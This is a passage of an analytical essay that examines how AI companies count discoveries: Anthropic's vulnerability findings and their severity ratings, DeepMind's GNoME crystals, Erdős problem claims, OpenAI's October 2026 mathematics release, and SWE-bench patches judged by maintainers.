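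A first tally from Stenberg circulated widely. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), it appears as 34 published reports, of which curl had rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and left nine undecided. By 18 November the team had reached an initial verdict on all 45, and the result looks rather different. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives these figures:

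| Verdict by curl's maintainers | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all low severity | 5 |
| Real bug but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Still, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) described real bugs, which is close to the rate on Anthropic's dashboard. The same people judged that 11% of the same reports described vulnerabilities. Stenberg concludes that the reports are of high quality but far too readily label findings as vulnerabilities.

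It isn't entirely clear whether the outside firms, when they confirm a finding, are confirming that it is a bug or that it is a vulnerability. On its dashboard, Anthropic describes their task first as deciding whether something is "a real bug" and later as deciding whether it is "a real vulnerability". For a widely used program with a strict security policy, such as curl, the difference can be enormous.

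Curl's rejections don't directly test the 94.2% figure, though VulnCheck cites them as a reason to doubt it. No outside firm had reviewed the curl reports, and 44 of the 45 were rated low, so they would have been among the last in line for review. The rejections may be better evidence about the unchecked candidates. As of May, Claude had rated 73% of all candidates medium or low. If many of those are like the curl reports, most could be real bugs but few of them vulnerabilities.

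A single project is weak evidence for that, and curl's team has also been raising its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability. It now treats as plain bugs some problems that it would once have accepted as vulnerabilities. Stenberg takes this into account but still finds the result unusual, because about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received earlier in 2026 were "just a bug", compared with 80% here.

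### Duplicates and withdrawn findings

Besides the dashboard's totals, Anthropic publishes a disclosure ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Most entries omit the details of the flaw until its disclosure period ends. VulnCheck has followed the ledger since it appeared. The September figures below are Garrity's. The November figures come from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), which draws on VulnCheck's later analysis.

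| Status in the ledger | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed to the maintainer | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Not yet disclosed | 191 | 193 |
| Fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Duplicate | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| All entries | 2,736 | 7,349 |

The number of duplicates rose from two to 1,654 in two months. (VulnCheck also gives 1,670 in one place, but the entries add up to 7,349 only with the smaller number.) VulnCheck takes the jump as proof of its September warning that the longer Anthropic holds back its findings, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the same flaws first.

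That explanation is probably wrong. In the dashboard's glossary, Anthropic reserves this label for entries that turned out to duplicate another of its own findings. If someone else had already reported the flaw, the entry would normally count as withdrawn. So the 1,654 mostly show that Claude reported the same bugs repeatedly and that Anthropic took a while to notice. VulnCheck's worry still has some basis, because by September Garrity had found 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

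Most of the duplicates seem to have been among the reports that skipped outside review. Poireault notes that in early October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers. A month later the dashboard listed 3,225 direct reports, one of the three figures that Anthropic had lowered. The drop of about 1,700 roughly matches the number of duplicates that appeared in the ledger. If the duplicates were direct reports, maintainers will have spent time reading many reports of bugs that Anthropic had already reported to them.

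It would also explain how the true-positive rate could rise while duplicates increased, which VulnCheck had asked about. The rate never included reports that no firm had reviewed, and a duplicate that a firm did review would have counted as valid, so neither would lower the rate. VulnCheck is right that this makes the rate a poor guide to how many new flaws Anthropic has found.

The 1,654 duplicates are 23% of the ledger, which suggests that many of the unreviewed candidates may also be repeats. The candidate and confirmed totals did not fall when Anthropic cleaned up its count of reports. The 6,009 confirmed findings may therefore cover noticeably fewer separate bugs.

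Withdrawn entries are harder to interpret. Anthropic may withdraw one because the finding was wrong, because it repeated a known issue, or because someone edited the details and the ledger needed a new entry. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the total of 419 how many were mistakes by the model.

### 217 fixes or 629

VulnCheck counts 217 fixes on 2 November, while the dashboard shows 629, and calls the result "a staggering failure". Both numbers come from Anthropic, but VulnCheck counts only the ledger entries with the status "fixed".

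The ledger and the dashboard nearly agree on everything else. The ledger's 4,866 disclosed entries and 217 fixed ones add up to 5,083 reports, four fewer than on the dashboard. The missing 412 patches are therefore probably among the entries still marked as disclosed. Perhaps Anthropic changes the status to "fixed" only when it publishes a finding's details, which may be long after the patch. The glossary defines "patched upstream" but not "fixed", and Anthropic had not responded to Poireault's questions when the article appeared.

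The dashboard's and the ledger's counts have differed from the start. In June, when the dashboard showed 88 advisories, VulnCheck found 27 fixed entries in the ledger. In September, Garrity recorded 202 fixed entries in the ledger and 421 patches on the dashboard, and concluded that the data didn't reconcile. Two months later, VulnCheck reported that Anthropic had added only 15 fixes since September. That is true of the ledger, but the dashboard's count rose by 208 over the same period.

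VulnCheck's own research also suggests that 217 is too low. VulnCheck attributes 442 CVE records to Anthropic, and software makers usually publish a record together with a fix. However, some of these records may be for flaws from outside the open-source programme, and one flaw can have several records.

KIberblick compared VulnCheck's article with the dashboard and mostly sided with Anthropic on the numbers. It accepted each of VulnCheck's figures but objected that using 217 instead of 629 made the fix rate look too low. It could also have objected to the denominator, since VulnCheck divides the fixes by all 37,966 findings, including unreported ones that maintainers had no chance to fix. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the 5,087 reports they had received, up from 6% in May.

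The 629 figure also has a weakness, because outsiders can't yet check most of it. Anyone can look up the 217 published entries and follow the links to their advisories, but for the other 412 patches they have to rely on Anthropic. So 217 is better understood as the number of fixes Anthropic had publicly documented. VulnCheck was right to point out how small that number still was after seven months, even if it was wrong to present it as the total number of fixes.

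KIberblick agrees with VulnCheck that maintainers bear the burden, and cites curl as an example. It notes that VulnCheck ends its article with an advertisement for its own products. But KIberblick has an interest too, because it runs KIberschutz, an AI-assisted search for flaws that it compares favourably with Anthropic's. KIberschutz has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them. KIberblick attributes this fix rate to checking every finding before a maintainer sees it.

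That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. KIberschutz and Anthropic averaged almost the same number of reports per project, eight and seven and a half, so volume alone may not explain the difference either. The projects, the age of the reports and the difficulty of the bugs could all matter, and with only 15 projects, one or two responsive maintainers could raise the rate a lot.

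### Why patches are slow to appear

Anthropic gave three reasons in May for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90-day disclosure window. Some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had to use Claude to look for the patches and probably missed some. Maintainers also had too much to do, and several had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

The first reason, the 90-day disclosure period, has become weaker with time. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by 22 May, so the period had ended for all of them by the end of August. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for bugs in those early reports, 967 of the reports would still have had no known patch after more than five months. Some were probably duplicates that Anthropic has since stopped counting, and maintainers may have fixed others without announcing it. The disclosure period can't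 explain the rest, so the remaining explanations are the maintainers' workload or their judgement that a bug wasn't worth fixing.

Maintainers' workload seems to have become worse. They had acknowledged 91% of Anthropic's reports in May but only 71% in November, though a large number of recent reports may explain part of the decline. On 26 October, curl began accepting reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, a change that KIberblick links to the "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

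Anthropic also said in May that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such bugs they had received. If the average covers only those 75, it leaves out bugs that were still unpatched, however long they had waited, so the true average could be far longer.

The number of flaws patched seems to depend more on who owns the code than on which model found them. In the same update, Anthropic reported that businesses using Claude Security, a tool for scanning their own code, had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model that was weaker at this work than Mythos Preview. Over several months, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Mythos Preview found, so ranking the two models by patches would put the weaker one first. Anthropic attributes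 the difference largely to businesses repairing their own software, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

A patch count can also give the model credit for other people's work. Anthropic's definition requires only that a patch landed after the report, and because many people now run AI tools on the same popular projects, another person's report may have prompted it. Even when Anthropic's report prompted the patch, the maintainer may have done most of the work. Stenberg found a few of the scanner's suggested patches almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through an overlong report and write the fix themselves.

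A patch also doesn't show that the flaw was a vulnerability. Within two weeks of receiving the 45 reports, curl's maintainers had dealt with all but 11 of the 41 real bugs, which makes about 30 repairs. At most five of these fixed vulnerabilities. The batch arrived three days after the latest dashboard update, so the dashboard's total of 629 includes none of these repairs. If Anthropic applies its definition literally, the next total will include all of them.

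## How serious a counted flaw is, and who decides

By May, Cloudflare had used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems. It rated 400 of them high or critical, so it could truthfully have reported either number. Anthropic counted only high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities when it announced that its partners had found more than ten thousand. Such a total depends on who rates the vulnerabilities and what scale they use.

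### Two severity scales

The most common scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an association of security teams. A rater answers eight questions about a flaw. Four are about how hard an attack would be: how close the attacker must get to the machine, whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and whether a victim has to do something. Three are about damage to the secrecy of data, its accuracy, and the running of the system. The last, called scope, is whether the damage spreads beyond what the flawed component controls. A fixed formula turns the answers into a score. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 to 10.0 critical.

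*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) gives a sample set of answers. The attack works over a network, but it requires special conditions, a basic account and action by a victim. It does minor damage to secrecy and accuracy and serious damage to the running of the system, and the damage spreads. The formula gives 5.27 points for damage and 1.30 for ease of attack, multiplies the sum by 1.08 because the damage spreads, and rounds up to 7.1, a high rating. If the rater decides that the damage doesn't spread, the same flaw scores 5.9, a medium rating.

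Mozilla rates bugs on its own scale, which uses similar names. A Firefox bug is high if normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it, and moderate if the victim must do something unusual and complicated. A low bug is an annoyance, such as a harmless crash. Mozilla makes no technical distinction between high and critical, but reserves "critical" for bugs that are already public or that attackers already use. Of the 271 Firefox 150 bugs Mozilla attributes to Mythos Preview, 180 were high, 80 moderate and 11 low. None were critical, but that isn't evidence about the model, because a bug that Mozilla finds and fixes privately would hardly ever qualify.

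Mozilla doesn't usually build an exploit before rating a bug high. It rates the bug by the type of crash and assumes that an attacker could exploit it with enough effort. This is a sensible way to decide what to fix, but it means Mozilla hasn't shown that each of the 180 bugs it rated high is dangerous. About two-thirds of Mozilla's bugs were rated high, compared with a fifth of Cloudflare's. Differences in the software, the search or the severity scale could explain the gap. Anthropic's May update doesn't specify which scales the partners used for their ten thousand flaws.

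### The projection of nearly 3,900

Anthropic has published one large check of Claude's own ratings, the May review, which covered 1,752 of the 6,202 candidates that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical.

| Reviewers' verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not real | 165 | 9.4% |

Claude was therefore three times as likely to overrate a real flaw as to report one that didn't exist. The 90.6% true-positive rate for this group counts all 493 overrated flaws as successes.

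Anthropic projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws by applying that 62.4% to the whole group, which gives about 3,873. Reviewers had already confirmed 1,094 of these. The other 2,779 or so, more than 70% of the total, would have to come from the 4,450 candidates that no one had reviewed. The projection assumes that reviewers would confirm those at the same rate as the ones they had reviewed, which weren't a random sample.

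If only 40% of the unreviewed candidates were real and serious, the total would be 2,874, and at 30% it would be 2,429. It would fall below 2,000 only at a rate of about 20% or less. Anthropic's broader claim of "thousands" is therefore much safer than the figure of 3,900.

The projection could also be too low, because it leaves out the 16,817 candidates that Claude rated medium or low. If 2% of those were really high or critical, there would be another 336.

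Anthropic's May total of 530 high- or critical-severity bugs reported to maintainers combines ratings from different sources. Anthropic used a firm's or maintainer's rating where it had one, but 175 of the 530 were direct reports with only Claude's rating. If reviewers had upheld 62.4% of those 175 ratings as well, the total would have been about 464.

### Claude, the review firms and maintainers

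A finding on Anthropic's dashboard can have up to three severity ratings. Anthropic records Claude's rating before any outside review, then adds the rating of any outside firm that examines the finding. It also adds the maintainer's rating if there is one, usually from a published advisory. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view when the two disagree about severity. From January, the rating will also determine whether a maintainer has 30 or 45 days before publication, so a busy maintainer will have a small reason to prefer "medium" to get more time.

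Claude rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe, according to VulnCheck's comparison of these ratings. The figures come from Garrity's September analysis of Anthropic's ledger. The comparison is fair because both percentages cover the same findings, those rated by both Claude and a maintainer. Garrity doesn't give the number of findings, but it was probably no more than a couple of hundred, since the ledger then listed only 202 fixed flaws.

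The 51.3% isn't directly comparable with the review firms' 62.4%, which is a share of the candidates Claude had rated high or critical, including some that weren't real. The firms agreed that 69% of the 1,587 real ones were high or critical. Garrity's percentages imply that maintainers agreed on at most 56% of the flaws Claude had rated that way. Maintainers therefore seem stricter than the firms, although the two groups rated different findings.

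Help Net Security reports a smaller comparison by Echo, the supply chain company that questioned the true-positive rate. For 27 findings that had CVE numbers, Echo compared Claude's severity ratings with independent CVSS scores and the maintainers' ratings.

| Severity | Claude | Independent scoring and maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

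The number of high or critical flaws falls by about a quarter, from 23 to 17, while critical flaws alone fall from eight to one. Anthropic's headline totals combine the two grades, which hides much of the disagreement.

One of the critical ratings was for a flaw in Temporal Server, which manages long-running tasks for other software. Claude described an attacker taking control of other users' tasks. Temporal's maintainers scored the flaw 2.3, or low, because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential and could affect only tasks they knew about. Claude rated a flaw in the storage system MinIO critical, while a security firm rated it high and MinIO itself rated it medium. An attacker would first need the system's master credential and could then only read data. Maintainers know how people set up their software, which is hard to learn from the code.

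Claude and the maintainers may also have used different scales. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) complained that the ledger gives severity grades without the CVSS answers behind them. With those answers, an outsider could see whether two raters disagreed about, for example, the access an attacker needs or the damage an attack would do.

Some of the gap would exist even if Claude had no tendency to exaggerate and made random mistakes in both directions. Its highest ratings would still contain more overestimates than underestimates, and a critical rating can't be too low. The firms mostly review findings Claude rated high or critical, so most of the errors they see are overestimates. To measure any bias properly, someone would have to review a random sample of all the candidates, including those Claude rated low.

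Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, avoided this problem when they tested other language models on 240 bug reports with a normal mix of severities. For each report, the software's owner and the person who reported the bug had agreed on a full CVSS rating. Depending on the model and prompt, the models rated 45% to 91% of the reports too high and 7% to 48% too low. When the prompt included a worked example, no model rated more than one of the 25 low-severity reports as low.

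Their explanation is that one plausible attack can justify a high score, whereas a low score requires evidence that nothing worse is possible, which bug reports rarely contain. One report showed that users of a website could change their email address without entering a password. When the researchers gave this report to a newer model, it inferred that an attacker could take over the account, a claim that was not in the report, and scored the flaw 6.1. After the researchers restructured the report to separate claims from observed effects, the same model scored the flaw 4.2.

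The eight models in the main test were old ones, such as GPT-4o, so the result may not hold for recent Claude models. Mythos Preview rated only 27% of its candidates high or critical in May, and OSS Scanner gave 44 of the 45 reports to curl a low rating. By comparison, about 36% of the version 3 CVSS ratings in the database behind Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) are high or critical. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview better at assessing severity than earlier models. Claude probably tends to overrate severity, but less than the older models did.

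### How consistently people rate flaws

A disagreement between Claude and a maintainer is an error by Claude only if the maintainer is right. Wunder and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to rate common kinds of flaw. For each of the five flaws where they compared answers about scope, roughly 60% of raters said the damage stays within the component and 40% said it spreads, regardless of which answer was correct. Changing the answer to this question moves the earlier example's score from 5.9 to 7.1.

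Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. Each person rated four flaws, so perhaps a quarter of the individual ratings changed. Raters with more years of CVSS experience did no better, but those who knew what the official documentation said about difficult cases did. About 30% of raters had never consulted that documentation.

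Wunder and colleagues also cite an earlier survey by Holm and Afridi, in which 38% of people's ratings fell in a different severity grade from that in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's catalogue of scored CVE records. Claude's grades differed from the reference ratings in 14 of Echo's 27 cases, or 52%. That is worse, but not drastically so, given the small sample and the survey's older version of CVSS. The direction of the differences is more unusual than their frequency, as Claude rated 13 of the 14 cases too high.

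The organisations that publish official scores disagree too. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared the NVD's ratings with those of the CNAs, the bodies that issue CVE numbers. For 73% of the CNAs, the median record differed from the NVD's version on at least one of the eight answers. Some differences are legitimate. For example, a company that ships a program with extra protections switched on may rate a flaw lower than the program's original developers do. NVD analysts told the researchers that they sometimes have to assume the worst because a description omits important details.

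The study gives little support for the idea that maintainers play down flaws in their own software. Where a CNA and the NVD disagreed, software vendors' scores were about 1.2 points higher, relative to the NVD's, than those of other CNAs. For open-source projects, Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference. Outsiders will have fewer chances to make such comparisons because in 2026, as Flashpoint notes, the NVD stopped trying to score every record.

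### Exploitation in the wild

Another option is to ignore the ratings and count the flaws that attackers have used. By 9 November, VulnCheck had evidence of attacks using two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic, or 0.45%. VulnCheck uses this low rate to argue that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. One of the two was a flaw in Ghost, a publishing platform, that let anyone read a site's database without logging in. Anthropic's dashboard lists it with a CVSS score of 9.1.

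The rate of exploitation is weak evidence about severity. Coordinated disclosure is meant to get a flaw patched before attackers learn of it, so a serious flaw may never be exploited because it was patched in time. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, warns that a CVSS score measures severity rather than risk.

Attackers have also had little time to exploit these flaws. In July, VulnCheck counted 126 CVE records from Anthropic's findings, so most of the 442 had probably been public for less than four months. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026) lists 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of the year. For 148 of them (30%), the first evidence of an attack came more than a year after the CVE record.

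Attacks enter the statistics only if someone notices and reports them, which skilled attackers try to prevent. The number of exploited flaws also depends on who counts them. For the same six months, Flashpoint lists 239 and the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists 82. CISA covers only software used by the federal government and its stakeholders.

Even if these problems were resolved, 0.45% would mean little without a base rate, the share of comparable flaws that attackers exploit. VulnCheck reports that newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 equalled 1.4% of the CVE records published in that period, which implies about 35,000 records. The same data can give very different estimates of how many exploited flaws to expect among Anthropic's 442.

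| Flaws included in the base rate | Approximate rate | Expected among 442 |
|---|---|---|
| All newly exploited flaws, including old ones | 1.4% | 6 |
| Exploited within a month of publication | 0.6% | 2 or 3 |
| Exploited in the month after publication, but not before | 0.2% | 1 |

The first rate is too high for this purpose because it includes flaws that had been public for years. The second includes flaws that attackers were already using when the CVE record appeared. Defenders probably learned of many of these flaws from the attacks, so those flaws aren't comparable with ones that Anthropic reported privately. The third rate leaves these out, but it is too low because many of the 442 had been public for more than a month. Two exploited flaws could therefore be more or fewer than expected. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 1.6%.

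A fair base rate would come from flaws that other researchers had also reported privately, matched for age and type of software, with attacks recorded in the same catalogue. The type of software matters because a third of the newly exploited flaws were in content management systems, which run websites. Ghost is one of these, but much of Anthropic's list is code libraries and specialised tools. Testing the severity ratings would also require comparing flaws rated high with flaws rated low, and two cases are far too few for that.

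### Low-severity flaws in combination

Severity ratings can also be too low, because raters usually consider one flaw at a time. For example, one flaw might reveal where a program keeps its data in memory, and another might let an attacker overwrite a few bytes. Each might be minor alone, but an attacker could use the first to learn where to write and the second to take over the program. According to Epoch AI, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks reported that Mythos Preview could chain low-severity bugs into high-severity exploits. A count of high-severity flaws would leave out every bug in such a chain.

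Severity scales differ in how they treat a flaw that is useful only in combination with something else. Mozilla acknowledges that one high-severity bug usually isn't enough to compromise Firefox, because an attacker must also get through its other defences. It still rates the bug high, which can allow for the possibility that the attacker has a second flaw. Temporal's maintainers rated their flaw low, at 2.3, partly because the attacker would need a credential first. If another flaw exposed that credential, the combination could be much more serious than the score suggests.

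The reports from Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks are a good reason not to dismiss low-severity findings, but they don't show how far the totals are off. Both companies are Glasswing partners, and Epoch AI's summary doesn't give the number of chains they found or the share of low-severity bugs involved. Regrading every bug in a chain would overcount serious flaws. If three low-severity bugs make one serious attack, rating all three high would add three to the high-severity total, even though fixing any one of them might stop the attack. The two companies instead used the chains to decide which low-severity bugs to fix.

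## What counts as a solved task

AI developers also publish counts of discoveries in mathematics, programming and science, and these counts depend on the same kinds of choices. In November 2023, for example, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystals, which it compared to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. GNoME proposed arrangements of atoms, and simulations estimated whether each would hold together or break down into other compounds. The 2.2 million were stable compared with materials already in the databases. When the researchers also compared the new crystals with one another, about 380,000 still counted as stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them.

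Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the shorter list in 2024. Many entries were close variants of known compounds, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce to be useful. They had not yet found a strikingly new compound, though they expected the list to contain some. They also objected to the word "materials" because they think a compound is a material only if it does something useful. Google DeepMind stood by its paper.

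Researchers at a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, which used some of GNoME's data, reported that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the laboratory's measurements and concluded that none of the 41 was new. About two-thirds were probably known compounds whose atoms were mixed more randomly than the laboratory's software had assumed. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, conceded that a person could have analysed the samples better but maintained that the project had shown what an automated laboratory could do. The robots had made real substances, so the dispute was mainly about whether anyone had made them before.

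### Ten Erdős problems

Mathematicians had a similar dispute in October 2025 over problems posed by Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom has been cataloguing these problems on a website since 2023. When Epoch AI announced a benchmark based on them, the site listed 1,217 problems, of which 652 were unsolved.

eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claim grew. On 12 October Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 had "solved" Problem 339 by discovering that someone else had solved it 20 years earlier. His quotation marks made the meaning clear. Mark Sellke, also of OpenAI, then wrote that the model had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and significant partial progress on eleven others. That was accurate too. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, passed the news on as solutions to ten previously unsolved problems, which was false.

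Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation. On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed, and Weil deleted his post. The count of ten was correct, but it was a count of solutions found in existing papers. Finding a forgotten paper is a useful skill, especially when its author used different terminology, but it is not evidence that a model can prove something new.

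The labels on Bloom's site mark a problem as open, proved, disproved, or "solved" if the question doesn't have a yes-or-no answer. An extra mark indicates that a computer has checked the proof. A problem marked as proved may have been proved in 1975 or last week, by a person or a machine, so counting label changes can't measure what AI has done.

Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, started a separate page for that purpose. He distinguishes between AI solutions with no known precedent, AI solutions for which someone later found an earlier one, and cases where the AI only searched the literature or translated a known proof into computer-checkable form. He also distinguishes full solutions from partial ones, and work the AI did alone from work it did with people. Tao warns that the problems vary enormously in difficulty and that people seldom report failures. Within a few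 months, by the page's count, AI tools had helped change the status of about 100 problems to solved, mostly by finding old solutions.

Even a new and correct answer may not be worth counting. In a project published in early 2026, Google DeepMind tried a Gemini-based system on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open, and mathematicians graded 200 of the candidate answers. They judged 63 technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had evidently meant. The others relied on a gap or ambiguity in the wording. Eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, which left five answers that seemed new. The number of solved problems could therefore be reported as 63, 13 or five, depending on the definition of "solved".

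Researchers at Google DeepMind have also proposed grading the importance of AI-assisted results separately from how much of the work the AI did. The highest level of importance is "landmark breakthrough", and the researchers placed none of their own results in the top two levels.

### The October 2026 release

A year after the Erdős episode, OpenAI published results that were new and in some cases extraordinary. They came from an unreleased model and appeared on 6 October 2026 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), each of the 372 results resolves an open problem or makes substantial progress on one. "Substantial progress" leaves room for judgement. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63% of the problems as fully solved and another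 27% as solved in special cases. That is about 234 full solutions, 100 solutions in special cases, and nearly 40 results that are neither.

Proving a special case of a conjecture can be major or minor progress. If the conjecture concerns all whole numbers, a proof for the even ones might contain the main idea or cover only the easy part. The 372 problems also came with 722 papers, so counting papers instead would have nearly doubled the total.

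| What OpenAI's model produced | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 372 results of any kind | About 4,000 problems attempted | 9% |
| About 234 full solutions | About 4,000 problems attempted | 6% |
| About 234 full solutions | 372 results | 63% |
| About 100 special cases | 372 results | 27% |
| 300 main results checked by computer | 719 manuscripts | 42% |

OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the number of attempts. In August it had published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it described as a selection, and a selection of successes can't give a success rate. Leech and colleagues note that the October rate of 9% is well below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The rate depends on which problems a company chooses, and the 4,000 were presumably much harder on average, so the lower rate doesn't show that the model had become worse.

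OpenAI checked many of the proofs with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. The 42% in the table is the share of manuscripts whose main result was verified, not the share of the 372 problems. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), summarising a report in The Verge, gives it as 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts (probably the original 722 less three that OpenAI withdrew). Those 300 results would cover 81% of the problems if each belonged to a different problem, but 40% if there were two per problem.

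A Lean check settles whether a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but someone still has to confirm that this statement is the one mathematicians cared about. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet done so for the whole set. In an earlier case, from late 2025, Harmonic's system Aristotle produced a correct, Lean-verified proof of Erdős Problem 124 as Bloom's site stated it. That wording turned out to omit a condition from another version of the problem. Aristotle had not solved that version, which was considerably harder.

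The most celebrated result in OpenAI's release carries little of this risk. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. These zeros lie within a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. Before October, mathematicians could exclude them only from a sliver at each edge that gets narrower further up or down the strip. OpenAI's model proved that none lie in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard Lean definition of the zeta function, so it would be hard to state the wrong theorem by accident.

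### Importance, novelty and dependence

That proof counts as one of the 372 results, the same as any special case in the release. Leech and colleagues consider at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal. They also report that the release covers 90 of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI models. Roughly 280 of the results are therefore about problems outside the top 500. Many of those may be good mathematics, but a total that gives them the same weight as the zeta function result isn't very informative. Ten results like that one would be stronger evidence of ability than several hundred routine ones.

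Novelty is harder to judge than correctness, partly because a theorem can be new while its method is old. The mathematician Roman Sauer, whose response appears in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised his own trick in two of the solutions. The trick replaces a geometric shape with a related object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert extended in a later paper. OpenAI's model used both papers to solve two problems that Sauer thought could hardly be further apart. Although he knew the method, he was stunned and called the solutions "deeply creative".

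Sauer's reaction seems right. He notes that mathematicians are commonly said to have only a few tricks that they use repeatedly, so a rule that denied credit for reusing a method would exclude much of what people publish. But his point also suggests that "solved an open problem" covers several abilities that a count can't separate, including recalling an obscure technique, noticing where it fits and inventing one from scratch. Even for the zeta function result, Leech and colleagues found that opinions differed on how original the ideas were, although nobody doubted that the theorem was surprising.

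The results also depend on one another. The model's proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, the question of whether an algorithm can always decide if an equation has solutions, covers the case in which the solutions are fractions and relies on two other new results from the same release. Four other papers in the release cite the zeta function proof. An error in one paper can therefore remove several from the total. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, the day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others.

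Three withdrawals out of 722 is a very low rate for research mathematics, but this was only the first day, and people had not had time to read most of the papers. Any further errors would be in the proofs without a Lean check.

### Code that passes tests

Programming benchmarks seem to avoid these difficulties because they grade each task automatically. SWE-bench Verified, for years the most cited one, contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives a model a real bug report or feature request and the project's code as it was at the time. The benchmark counts the task as "resolved" if the model's patch passes a set of tests, including tests the project added with its own fix.

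In real projects, a patch must pass the tests and a maintainer must also accept it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured the difference between passing and being accepted in a study published in March 2026. Four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the tasks. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

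The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human patches. Some of the rejections reflect disagreement between maintainers, and standards may also have changed. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

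After this adjustment, the models' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers' standard than under the tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Their reasons ranged from poor style to damage elsewhere in the program, and some patches didn't fix the problem.

METR cautions that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. Many of the style problems might disappear if someone gave the model the project's guidelines. But METR also made the task easier for the models in one way, by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests even though most projects would require tests.

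The study gives weaker evidence about progress over time. Scores under the maintainers' standard rose about 10 points a year more slowly than scores under the tests, but the difference was only marginally significant. When METR looked only at models that had been the best available when they came out, the difference shrank to about four points, with a margin of error several times as large. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the finding that half of passing patches were unacceptable may not apply to current models. But tests still check less than a maintainer does, which is the reason for the gap.

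Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that a project's tests often check for one specific change, so they may reject a different solution that works just as well. METR looked for such cases and found only one among 27 tasks, but people had already screened SWE-bench Verified to remove such tasks. On a benchmark without that screening, strict tests could lower the number of resolved tasks by more or less than lenient tests raise it.

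### One attempt or the best of several

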